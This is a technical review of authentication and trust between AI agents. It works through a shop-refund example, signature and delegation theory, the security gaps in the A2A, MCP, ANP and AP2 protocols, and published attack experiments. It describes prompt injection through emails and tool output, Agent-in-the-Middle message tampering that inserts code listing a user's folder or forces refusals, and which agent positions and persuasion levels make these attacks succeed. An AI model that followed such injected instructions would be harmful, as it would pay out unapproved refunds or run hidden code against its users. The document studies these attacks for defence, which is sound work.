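The rule requires a statement from the manager, but the handoff contains only a quotation of the manager. Lampson and colleagues note that a quotation does not prove that the quoted party said anything, because whoever is quoting "could be mistaken or lying". B should therefore refuse, even though the signature is valid.

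The manager could fix this by delegating. In the theory, anyone may appoint others to speak for them, so the manager can sign a statement that A speaks for the manager. Doing this without limits is very risky, because anything A says would then count as the manager's word. Lampson and colleagues also allow delegation that covers only certain statements, which here might be approvals of refunds up to 150 dollars. B can then pay the 120 dollars without asking whether a manager looked at this order. If a customer has fooled A, the payment is still a mistake, but it is authorised and the limit caps the loss.

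### The ends of an end-to-end check

The usual argument for signing handoffs when TLS already protects each connection comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argue that some functions, such as reliable file transfer, need the knowledge of the applications at the two ends. Checks along the way can improve speed, but the applications at the two ends still have to do the final check.

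The best example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a faulty gateway at MIT. The network used a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But no checksum covered the data while it sat inside a gateway. One gateway started swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one buffer to another. This corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

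Saltzer and colleagues say the application must likewise check that a message is authentic, even if the network encrypts everything. They also warn that identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network can let a few damaged packets through. Someone listening to a recorded message can't do that, so the network should deliver the recording accurately.

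A's signature is an end-to-end check on the wording of the refund request, because that wording originates with A and is sent to B. The approval originates with the manager, so A is an intermediary for it, much like the MIT gateway. A receives one text and sends another, and its signature covers only the text it sends. To check the approval end to end, B needs evidence from the manager or from the system where managers record their decisions.

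Similarly, a signed receipt from B does not prove that the customer got the money. The ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but these confirmations were of little use to applications because they did not show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Banks rely on audits partly for this reason. If the shop compares refunds with recorded approvals every evening, it will catch false claims and altered amounts, though only after the money has left.

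### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler collected statistics about its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file, which was in that same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

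Every identity check was correct. The request to open the file did come from the compiler, and the compiler did have permission. Hardy argues that the compiler worked for two parties, with some authority from each, and could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. A is in the same position, because it has the shop's authority to request refunds and also takes requests from customers. When an email leads A to request a refund that nobody approved, A's signature is valid, as the compiler's permission was, but A is using the shop's authority for the customer's purpose.

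Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use that thing. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user with no rights to the billing file would have none to give. In the shop, a manager's approval could create a token good for one refund of up to 120 dollars on order 81. A customer could not create a token for order 82 by naming that order in an email.

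This suits a compiler better than an agent. A programmer can write the compiler to always use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. If A holds tokens for several orders and lets its model choose among them, a well-written email may influence that choice. A can still issue only refunds that somebody approved, so I expect capabilities to prevent most of the damage even here.

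### Three generals with signatures

B might also ask other agents what they have heard. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies when that works. In the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

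Without signatures, three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if even one is a traitor. If Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat", he cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying. In general, agreement without signatures requires more than two thirds of the generals to be loyal.

Signatures remove this limit. Suppose a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. The lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other, so each has two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed, and both know he is the traitor. If they follow the same fixed rule for conflicting orders, they also take the same action.

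In the shop, A could be the commander, with B and a bookkeeping agent as the lieutenants. If A asks B to pay 120 dollars but tells the bookkeeper the amount is 12, the two can compare signed messages and catch the discrepancy. But if A sends both of them the same false statement about a manager, they will find that their messages match and the signatures are valid, and they will agree. This satisfies both of the paper's conditions, because when the commander is disloyal, the conditions require only that the lieutenants follow the same order, not that the order be a good one.

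Lamport and colleagues note that a computer's faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithm only ensures that all processors use the same value. An important input therefore needs more than one device. For example, a missile defense system needs more than one radar.

### Reviewers that fail together

The shop could instead have five agents review each large refund and require three approvals. Voting schemes like this tolerate a limited number of faulty participants, so they help only if the participants don't all fail at once. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, assume that failures are independent. To make that realistic under attack, they recommend that every machine run different code on a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. Five copies of one language model have almost none of this diversity,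 so they are likely to fail together.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a bad refund 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more of the five will approve it less than 1% of the time. If they always err together, the figure is 10%, the same as with one reviewer. An attacker who has found a sentence that reliably fools the model can get bad refunds approved much more than 10% of the time.

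*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a vote in which every reviewer authenticates correctly, follows the protocol and signs its vote, but the group still approves an invalid action. The paper keeps the usual bound, f, on arbitrarily faulty reviewers and adds a second number, e, for the rule-abiding reviewers that might endorse the same invalid action. Such an action can collect up to f + e signatures, so the approval threshold has to be higher than f + e. If all the reviewers share one weakness, e includes all of them, and no threshold is high enough.

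Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models. On questions from the HELM benchmark that both got wrong, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though they have no publicly known connection. These models are old, but the paper also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so newer models may have the same problem.

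Even models with nothing in common will fail together if they rely on the same false evidence. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the smallest number of underlying faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action:

$$\kappa=\min\{s : h(s)\ge m\}$$

Here m is the number of approvals needed, and h(s) is the largest number of reviewers that s faults can reach. If all five reviewers read only A's handoff, one false sentence reaches them all, so κ is 1. He and Yu prove that κ can stay at 1 no matter how large the group is, and that adding reviewers without raising m never increases κ. One reviewer that looks up the approval in the shop's records is probably more useful than ten that reread the handoff.

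Some experiments are more favourable to voting. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) tested seven agents running on a mix of models. An attacker succeeded with probability 0.86 under a permissive rule and 0.48 when at least half of the agents had to propose the same action independently. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), He and Yu report a larger gain. On 500 invented infrastructure changes, a varied panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe ones, while a single reviewer approved 18.5%. They also point out that reviewers have to read the proposal and its evidence, so an instruction hidden there can reach all of them.

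*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of seven language-model agents reached consensus on school mathematics problems even with six malicious members. This does not refute the one-third limit, because an agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and reject a wrong answer, whereas the lieutenants know only what the others tell them. B, like the lieutenants, has only the word of others on whether a manager approved a refund. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical results assume a fixed number of faulty participants, but a malicious prompt can spread from one agent to the next.

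### What changes when the message is prose

In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham advise designers to write each message so that its interpretation depends only on its content, and so that the content can be stated in a plain English sentence. A handoff between agents is already in plain English, but its interpretation depends on much more than its content.

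Prose has no fixed syntax that separates data from instructions. If agent A quotes a customer's email containing "refund order 82 as well", A's signature covers that sentence too, and agent B's model may follow it. Quotation marks or labels around the email can help, but only if the model treats the text inside them as data.

The effect of a sentence also depends on what else the model reads. "Treat this order like the last one" may lead to a refund or a refusal, depending on which order B's memory lists as the last. An attacker who cannot change that signed sentence may be able to change B's memory or the policy document B looks up, so that B acts differently even though the signature is still valid.

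A signature does not carry over to a paraphrase. Suppose A signs "Refund 120 dollars on order 81 once the parcel is back", and an agent C, whose job is to shorten long handoffs, writes "Refund 120 dollars on order 81". By design, A's signature does not match C's text. C can sign its own version, but B then has only C's word for what A wanted. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, this is C quoting A. If another agent, D, rewrites the text again, B has only D's word for what C said about A.

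C can attach A's signed original so that B's harness can verify what A wrote. But an ordinary program cannot check whether C's summary preserves the original's meaning, and if B's model reads the original to check, the summary saves it no reading. It is more practical to keep the order number, the amount and any conditions in a separate signed block that C must pass on unchanged, and to let C shorten only the rest.

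### Agents that obey only signed instructions

Requiring a valid signature from an authorised party does protect some agents from instructions hidden in a web page, because the page's author has no key. If B accepts only a signed command with an order number and an amount, and ordinary code carries it out, nobody can use a web page or email to command B directly, though they could still fool A.

Xuchen Suo's Signed-Prompt proposal of 2024 was an early attempt to bring this idea to language models. It replaced sensitive command words from authorised users with strings that rarely appear in normal text, and taught the model to act only on those strings. An injected "delete" would do nothing. Despite the name, the method used no digital signatures. The strings worked like passwords, so anyone who learned one could use it, and the model itself had to check them.

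*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) moves the check out of the model. An agent that breaks a user's request into steps creates an "authenticated prompt" for each step. Each one carries the agent's signature, its parent prompt, the user's original request and a policy. The policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as a rate limit. A new prompt may allow only resources that both its own policy and its parent's policy allow. It inherits every denial, and the strictest constraint applies. Code in front of each tool verifies the signature and the policy, and refuses the call if either check fails.

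"Authenticated context" protects the agent's stored history and results in a similar way. Each record belongs to one user or agent, and every step extends a chain of hashes:

$$H_{n+1}=\mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, \text{result})$$

Here σ is the signature on the request that produced the result. If somebody later inserts "User is admin" into the history, the hashes no longer match. Sequence numbers prevent replays. The record can also hold signed proof that a required step, such as an approval, took place.

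Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about the policies:

1. A prompt never has more permissions than the prompts it came from.
2. Once a policy denies a resource, every later prompt in the chain is denied it too.
3. No chain of prompts exceeds a fixed length.
4. If the user's original prompt denies a resource, no later prompt can reach it.

The proofs are short. Intersecting two sets never adds a member, the code rejects chains that are too long, and the fourth theorem follows from the second. The theorems are useful because they hold whatever the model writes. If the original policy caps refunds at 100 dollars, no email, however persuasive, can get a 120-dollar refund from B.

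The guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot break the cryptography, tamper with the registry of agents or compromise the companies that run the models. Every tool call also has to pass through the checking code, and the policy has to be right. Rajagopalan and Rao name policy writing as the biggest limitation, and say that their system does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

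That is where unsigned text still gets in. Their threat model gives the attacker complete control over the documents and outside data that the agent must read to do its job. Suppose A reads the customer's false email and derives the step "refund 120 dollars on order 81". A signs that prompt with its own key and includes the correct parent and policy. If the policy allows refunds of up to 200 dollars, all four theorems hold and the customer gets the money. Chen and colleagues have tested this kind of injection before signing. The hash chain does not help, because it preserves an email that was already false when it arrived. This refund would be stopped by requiring the manager's signed approval, which A cannot produce.

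Only an optional layer of the system checks meaning. It uses a model to score how far a step has drifted from the user's original request, and Rajagopalan and Rao describe it as advisory. It might still miss the refund, because refunding a customer is a normal part of handling a complaint.

The paper reports that the system detected every attack in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. This perfect score is weak evidence, because the paper leaves the full details of the evaluation to later appendices and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system builds on. In the paper's example of an injection, a document contains an instruction to search a file called credentials.txt, and the policy denies access to anything with "credential" in its name. The signatures prevent anyone from removing that rule along the way, but they would not protect a sensitive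 file that the policy didn't cover.

In a stricter design, the harness would use the signed request to set the list of permitted actions before the model reads anything unsigned. The email could then change what A writes to the customer but could not add a refund to the list. This would work well for a monthly report or a routine file transfer. It is harder to use with a support agent, because the shop wants the agent to read the complaint before deciding whether a refund is due.

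## What agent protocols authenticate, according to analyses of their specifications

The shop runs both A and B, so its developers can decide for themselves what A signs and what B checks. Agents from different companies need a shared protocol to settle this. Four protocols matter most here:

- A2A carries tasks and messages between agents.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data.
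- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents identify each other across the open internet.
- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, lets an agent buy things for a user.

### What each protocol signs

| Protocol | What carries a signature | Who signs | What the signature leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | The agent card, optionally | Whoever publishes the card | Every task and message |
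| MCP, July 2026 revision | No message | Nobody | Every request and result |
| ANP, in its open-source toolkit | Each HTTP request | The requesting agent | The body, unless the signature covers a hash of it |
| AP2 0.2 | The basket, the mandates and the receipts | The merchant, the user or a trusted provider, the shopping agent, the payment processor | Catalogue text, tool results and messages between agents |

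An agent card is a file in which an agent publishes its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts. Clients read it before they send anything, so anyone who can replace the card can direct them to a different machine. The publisher can sign the card, and the signature covers the canonical form of the JSON, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Signing the card and checking the signature are both optional. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes them as two separate settings that a developer has to turn on.

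Even a signed card does not cover the refund request that A sends afterwards. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABREAK* that A2A messages do not carry the client's identity. Each agent learns only its immediate caller's identity from the connection, so if B is behind a gateway, it cannot check what A wrote.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined the 2024 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and found no message authentication, integrity check or replay protection beyond what the transport provides. The project's announcement of the 28 July 2026 revision, which it calls the largest since launch, does not list message signing among the main changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients identify themselves with access tokens. Since mid-2025, each token has had to specify the server it is for, according to *The MCP Security Implementation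 Playbook*. This limits where a thief can use the token, but the token does not authenticate the text of a request.

The July revision also removed sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Akamai warns that the server cannot trust the returned identifier without checking it. A MAC suits this check well because the server both creates and verifies the tag, so it never has to share the key. The tag should also cover the client's name, or one client could present another's identifier.

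In ANP, an agent's name is a decentralised identifier, which leads to a document containing the agent's public keys. In *AgentConnect*, the open-source toolkit, agents sign their requests by default with HTTP message signatures, a 2024 internet standard (RFC 9421). The sender lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, such as the address and certain headers. The body cannot be listed directly, so to protect the refund text, A has to put a hash of the body in the Content-Digest header and list that header, and B has to recompute the hash. AgentConnect adds the header "when needed", so developers should check that it is present.

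Such a signature survives proxies and gateways. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft that applies the same method to web crawlers, gives this as a reason for signing at the HTTP layer.

AP2 has the most elaborate signatures of the four. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fit together in version 0.2, from April 2026. The merchant first signs the finished shopping basket. The user then approves two signed authorisations, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user agreed to the purchase, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that the user agreed to pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different basket.

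A user who wants the agent to buy something later, unattended, signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price, and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the purchase mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check that those mandates stay within the user's limits. This is the limited delegation that Lampson and colleagues described in 1992.

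### Searching five protocols for missing rules

Researchers who analyse a specification ask what someone could do while every participant follows its rules. A single permitted sequence of steps that leads to a bad outcome proves that the specification has a gap. It does not show how often anyone exploits the gap, and a product may have protections that its protocol does not require.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for such sequences in MCP, A2A and three other protocols. They specified each one in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. For MCP, they first extracted 37 rules from eight documents and recorded whether each was a requirement, a recommendation or an option. A program then explored every state that a small version of the system, with two or three agents, could reach. If a state violated one of eleven security principles,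 the program returned the steps that led there.

Their attacker has the usual Dolev-Yao powers over the network and three more:

- *Prompt injection:* he plants instructions in a tool's output.
- *Capability inflation:* he forges or exaggerates the list of things that a tool or an agent can do.
- *Delegation amplification:* he passes on more authority than he received.

Signatures help with only part of this. They can expose a forged list of capabilities, but not an exaggerated one that its owner signed. The principle against delegation amplification resembles the first theorem of Rajagopalan and Rao, that permissions never grow along a chain:

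$$\text{delegated}(A,B)\subseteq\text{original}(A)$$

An agent must only delegate permissions that it already has. A2A does not enforce this principle because its specification sets no limit on what an agent can pass on.

Zheng and Zhang count 33 violations but have withheld the full table until they finish disclosing the problems. The weaknesses they describe include these:

- *MCP:* servers must sanitise the output of tools, but the reference software does not do this. User consent and logging are only recommendations, and nothing forces a server to revoke credentials when a session closes.
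- *A2A:* besides the missing limit on delegation, there are no requirements for consent or audit records.
- *Agent Communication Protocol:* the rules require neither audit records nor a safe response to errors.
- *Agent Client Protocol*, which connects code editors to coding agents: an agent can write to any file, and asking permission before running a tool is optional.
- *ANP:* the message format and the rules for sessions are incomplete.

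The last result probably does not apply to the ANP in the table above. Zheng and Zhang expand ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describe a white paper, whereas AgentConnect implements the Agent Network Protocol, with signed requests. The finding about MCP sessions is also out of date, because the July revision removed them.

Many of the other failures are omissions, which Zheng and Zhang distinguish from broken requirements. The only clear breach in the list is that MCP's reference software does not sanitise its output. Even in that case, it is hard to say what would count as compliance when the output is prose.

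Five further models combined protocols, and 20 of the 21 properties checked in them failed. In one case, an instruction injected through an MCP tool passes through an agent that also uses A2A and widens a delegation in A2A. Neither protocol has a rule for the agent that connects them. If that agent signed its A2A messages, the signatures would still be valid.

### Eleven gaps in A2A

Lotfi and colleagues studied only A2A, in more detail. They assumed that connections are secure and that every participant follows every rule and turns on every optional protection, including card signing. Their attacker is an authenticated participant who exploits gaps in the rules.

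They used language models to turn the specification into a state machine, which lists the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a task might go from "submitted" to "working" and pause for a login before it finishes. They ran the models over the text twice, once for definitions and once for rules containing words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. This produced 929 statements, of which 283 described states or changes of state. After they merged duplicates, the state machine had 37 states and 76 transitions.

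The models then searched the map for paths with a missing check, and an automated attempt to refute each finding eliminated one of the 17 candidates. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, rejected four false alarms and one duplicate, and kept 11. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the specification, proposed nine attacks in two runs, all wrong. So the map clearly helped, although nobody knows how many gaps the search missed.

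The shop would worry most about a gap in how A2A handles context identifiers. A2A lets B keep a conversation's history under a context identifier so that later tasks can build on it. It assigns each task to the client that created it but gives the context no owner. If the courier's agent, C, is also a client of B and learns the identifier of A's conversation, C can start a task in that conversation, and B's answer may draw on the shop's earlier approvals. C's messages also stay in the history that B reads the next time A sends a task.

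A signature on C's message would show B that the message came from C, which B already knows from the login. But B has no rule that bars C from entering A's conversation. Lotfi and colleagues propose that each context should belong to the client that created it, and that B should reject any other client unless the owner has shared the context.

Lotfi and colleagues do not say which gaps message signatures would close, but a rough sorting is possible:

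| Gap in A2A | Would signing every message close it? |
|---|---|
| An agent can claim skills it lacks | No, it can sign the false claim |
| Clients lack a firm rule for which card-signing keys to trust | No, message signatures would need trusted keys too |
| One client can enter another's context | No, B needs an ownership check |
| Updates can continue after a client loses access | No |
| The pieces of a long result lack an integrity check | Probably, if the signature covers the whole result |
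| A task can change between a permission check and its use | No |
| An agent can send notifications to an unverified address | No |
| A request for authorisation can grow in scope | No, it needs a limit |
| The original user's identity disappears along a chain of agents | Partly, if the user's signed request travels along the chain |
| Agents can wait for each other in a circle | No |
| A paused task can wait forever | No |

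When an agent far down the chain needs a password or token, its request reaches the user without any record of which agent made it, so the user may give a credential to an agent that should not have it. If each agent signed only its own messages, the user would still see only the signature of the agent that delivered the request. Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose a signed record of the whole chain, along with credentials that work only for the agent they name. They formally modelled this fix and their fixes for context ownership and false skills. In each model, the failure occurred under A2A's existing rules and disappeared when they added the new rule.

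Message signatures are more useful in A2A than the table suggests, because the study assumed secure connections and left out network attackers, which removes most of the problems that signatures solve. In plain A2A, a dishonest gateway could still alter a refund without B noticing.

### What goes into an AP2 mandate before anyone signs it

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested prompt injection on an earlier version of AP2, observes that correct signatures do not make the information in a mandate trustworthy. Aviv and colleagues worked out what this means for version 0.2 by following a purchase from the first key exchange to the stored receipts in five arrangements of agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, eight of which scored as high risk in at least one arrangement.

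In one demonstration, a user asks a group of shopping agents for a camera costing no more than 50 dollars. The merchant's catalogue and price tool make it appear that the purchase needs authorisation for up to 80 dollars. One agent is supposed to stop this, but an update to its prompt has made it too lenient. The user sees the extra 30 dollars presented as headroom, approves the mandate, and pays 80 dollars for the same camera. Nobody forged anything, and the payment is within the limit the user signed.

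The proposed fix for this case uses ordinary code to compare the ceiling with the user's original limit. Text from a merchant may state a price but can never raise the ceiling. The approval screen must show the exact maximum.

Another demonstration involves a field that describes a purchase's risk to the payment companies. In Google's reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in this field, and nobody checks where the values came from, so a fraudster who runs his own shopping agent can describe his purchase as safe. A signature from that agent would not prevent this, because the fraudster controls its key. Aviv and colleagues want the payment companies to accept the field only inside the signed mandate or with a signature from an authorised source.

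Aviv and colleagues propose signatures in their fixes for three of the eight high-risk threats. The first involves the risk field. The second involves a shared tool that cannot distinguish callers' roles. To fix this, each call would carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction. In the third, an attacker tampers with discovery to move the purchase to an older version of AP2 with weaker replay protection. A signed agent card could prevent this attack. Aviv and colleagues describe cards as "unsigned by spec", but A2A 1.0 allows signing.

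The risk scores are judgements of severity. Each is the average of a standard severity score and a score for how much agents make the problem worse, both out of 10, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and not yet real incidents. For poisoned information before signing, this gives

$$\frac{8.3+6.5}{2}\times 0.97\approx 7.2,$$

just above the threshold of 7.0 for high risk. Eight other experts rated a sample of the threats, and their ratings led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. That makes the scores fairly reproducible, but it does not make them estimates of how often an attack will happen. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

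They also warn that a proof in a tool such as Tamarin can miss these attacks. If the model includes the mandates but not how the agent chose their contents, the tool may verify the protocol as secure even though the user still pays 80 dollars.

### AttestMCP, MCPS and the Orange architecture

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that adds an HMAC-SHA256 tag, a timestamp and a nonce to every message. Clients reject messages more than 30 seconds old, and each server needs a certificate listing what it may do. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, later describes a simpler core with an HMAC on each tool call and a table of permitted calls for the session. Like the policies of Rajagopalan and Rao, the table applies regardless of any instructions injected into the model's input.

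In tests with 847 attack scenarios and three models from 2024, AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The HMAC probably accounts for little of this reduction, because the attacker in these tests either controls an MCP server or plants text in documents that a server retrieves, and in both cases the server can produce valid tags. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest improvements to two other parts of AttestMCP: requiring the user's permission before data passes between servers, and labeling requests from servers so that they cannot be mistaken for the user's. They report no test of the HMAC alone.

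The paper reports that attacks spreading from one server to another succeed 8.7% of the time with AttestMCP, which is also hard to reconcile with its other results. A separate comparison in the paper gives a rate of 31.7% when users approve each transfer, which is AttestMCP's default. The rate is 8.7% only when the system blocks all transfers, and agents then completed 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2% without isolation.

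Injection through retrieved content still succeeded 18.4% of the time, and Maloyan and Namiot say that no protocol can solve this. Part of the study is also out of date, because servers no longer initiate requests in the newer text from the Model Context Protocol project. An attack that disguises a server's request as the user's would therefore have to take another form.

MCPS, an internet draft, replaces the shared key with key pairs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes it as signing messages with ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve scheme, and assigning servers progressive levels of trust. The signatures would let an auditor check which server sent a result, but a trust level based on past behaviour would not reveal the first false result a server sends. Acharya and Gupta checked twelve MCP defences against a list of 23 attacks, and none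 covered more than 34% of it. They calculate a theoretical coverage of 91% for their own combination of defences.

The most ambitious design comes from Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange. Each agent has a decentralised identifier and receives short-lived credentials for a particular task. A shared ledger holds the public keys and a list of revoked credentials. Mutual TLS protects each connection, and a signed envelope protects the message across several hops. The envelope uses CBOR, a binary format, which avoids the problems caused by intermediaries that rewrite JSON.

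An optional part of the design uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a message satisfies a rule without revealing the message. An agent could prove that a refund is below 200 dollars while hiding the exact amount. But Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucinated or malicious result also produces a valid proof if it satisfies the rule.

The proofs take a lot of computing, and the envelope grows as each agent adds its own proofs. A revoked agent may still be able to open a connection until the ledger records the revocation. Signatures that resist quantum computers would make the envelope larger still. Those made with ML-DSA, one standard scheme, take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. Budzyn and colleagues present an architecture rather than a finished system, and they expect some of these limits to become clear only when somebody builds it.

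## Experiments that tamper with unauthenticated agent messages

Hossain and colleagues note in their review that agents typically exchange messages without cryptographic authentication. Several research groups have tested how attackers can exploit this. Most build on *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle.

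### One victim, four ways to connect the agents

The attacker in this study can read and change the messages that reach one agent, the victim. He knows what task the group is working on, but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. He cannot touch the agents, their tools or any other messages. In the shop, this would be someone who controls only the link into B. He uses his own language model to write the altered messages and adapt them as the conversation goes on.

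He, Lin and colleagues built their groups with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source toolkits, and ran all the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They connected the agents in four ways:

- *Chain:* three agents work in sequence, and the last one gives the answer. The victim is the second.
- *Tree:* two parent agents have two children each. The children discuss the task and report to their parents, who settle the answer. The victim is one of the children.
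- *Complete:* three agents all talk to each other, and a separate model reads the discussion and decides. The victim speaks second.
- *Random:* four agents get new connections before each task, and a separate model again decides.

The tasks were biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and short programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. On the exam, the attacker wanted the group to submit its answer shifted four letters along the alphabet, so that C became G. On the programming problems, he wanted the code to include an extra function that lists the contents of the computer's user folder. In separate runs on all the tasks, he wanted the group to refuse to help. An attack counted as successful only if the final output showed the intended result, not just any wrong answer.

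The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across both toolkits and the relevant tasks.

| Structure | Shifted exam answer | Extra function in the code | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

No attack success rate was below 40%. The chain structure had the highest rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of toolkit, task and aim, probably because everything the last agent learns has passed through the victim, whereas in the complete structure the other agents can object.

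He, Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra function gets through so often because the program still solves the intended problem. A shifted answer is easier to notice, because MMLU options run only from A to D. An answer of G is impossible, and a single line of code could reject it, but chains of GPT-4o agents still submitted such answers in more than three quarters of cases.

### Late messages and persuasive attackers

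The attacker's choice of agent matters a lot. With AutoGen on the biology questions, moving the attack from a child to a parent in the tree raised the success rate for shifted answers from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete structure, targeting the third speaker instead of the second raised it from 43.9% to 95.3%. The third speaker goes last, so the others have less chance to object before the separate model decides. The success rate for refusals rose only slightly because it was already above 93%.

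*MESA* (2026) uses the same idea to find which links most need protection. It runs a task normally, then repeats it with relevant but false information on one link at a time, while the later agents run as usual. An organization that cannot authenticate every link at once could use a test like this to decide where to start.

The attacker's writing matters as well. He, Lin and colleagues compared three levels of persuasiveness, which differed in how much authority the attacker claimed, how much evidence he offered and how firmly he insisted. These are the results for shifted biology answers in AutoGen:

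| Structure | Least persuasive | Middle | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 19.5% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Complete | 13.6% | 30.3% | 43.9% |

The main experiments all used the most persuasive level, so the finding that success never fell below 40% applies to an attacker who argues well. A less persuasive attacker would often have failed at this aim. Getting the group to refuse took much less skill, and even the least persuasive version succeeded in 79.8% of cases in the tree structure and 74.1% in the complete structure.

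### Why ChatDev resisted and MetaGPT did not

The researchers also attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company, again trying to add the extra function. The ranges cover HumanEval, MBPP and a set of small software projects.

| System | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Product manager | 90.4–100% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 98.3–100% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 96.3–100% |
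| MetaGPT | Engineer | 75.7–100% |
| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief executive | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 45.4–55.9% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 60.1–69.3% |

MetaGPT is essentially a chain of agents, and He, Lin and colleagues found nothing in it that monitors or corrects messages. Even though the product manager doesn't write code, an instruction inserted into its messages can pass down the chain to the engineer, which writes code.

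ChatDev divides the work into phases, each with a fixed goal and output. In the opening phase, for example, the agents may discuss only what form the product should take. He, Lin and colleagues believe the attack failed against the two executives because a demand for extra code does not fit the output of that phase. The attack often worked against the technology officer and the programmer, who take part in the coding phase, where such a demand does fit.

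The 0% applies only to this aim. Targeting the chief executive might work quite well for someone who wanted ChatDev to build the wrong product, but the study did not test that. A fixed format would likewise stop only some attacks in the shop. If A could send B only an order number and an amount, an attacker could not add a story about a manager but could still change 120 to 1,200. Fixed formats also don't suit open-ended work such as scientific debate, the example He, Lin and colleagues give.

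### Repeating the attack on other models

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reused the refusal version of the attack to test a message filter. The agents ran in Camel on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 73.5 to 94.6% of the time.

The filter uses a model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text influences the model's processing. Small classifiers use these weights to estimate whether a message is false, illogical, irrelevant or otherwise untrustworthy. The filter reduced the attack's success rate to between 14.1% and 24.8%, but it also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when there was no attack.

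He, Dai and colleagues then added a rule that removes an agent from the group if the filter flags more than 80% of its recent messages. The attack's success rate fell to 2.5% or less. But no agent is malicious in this attack, so the rule removes an honest agent because of text that somebody else wrote. That may help an attacker who wants to disable the group. A failed MAC check would at least show that the message does not match what the sender tagged.

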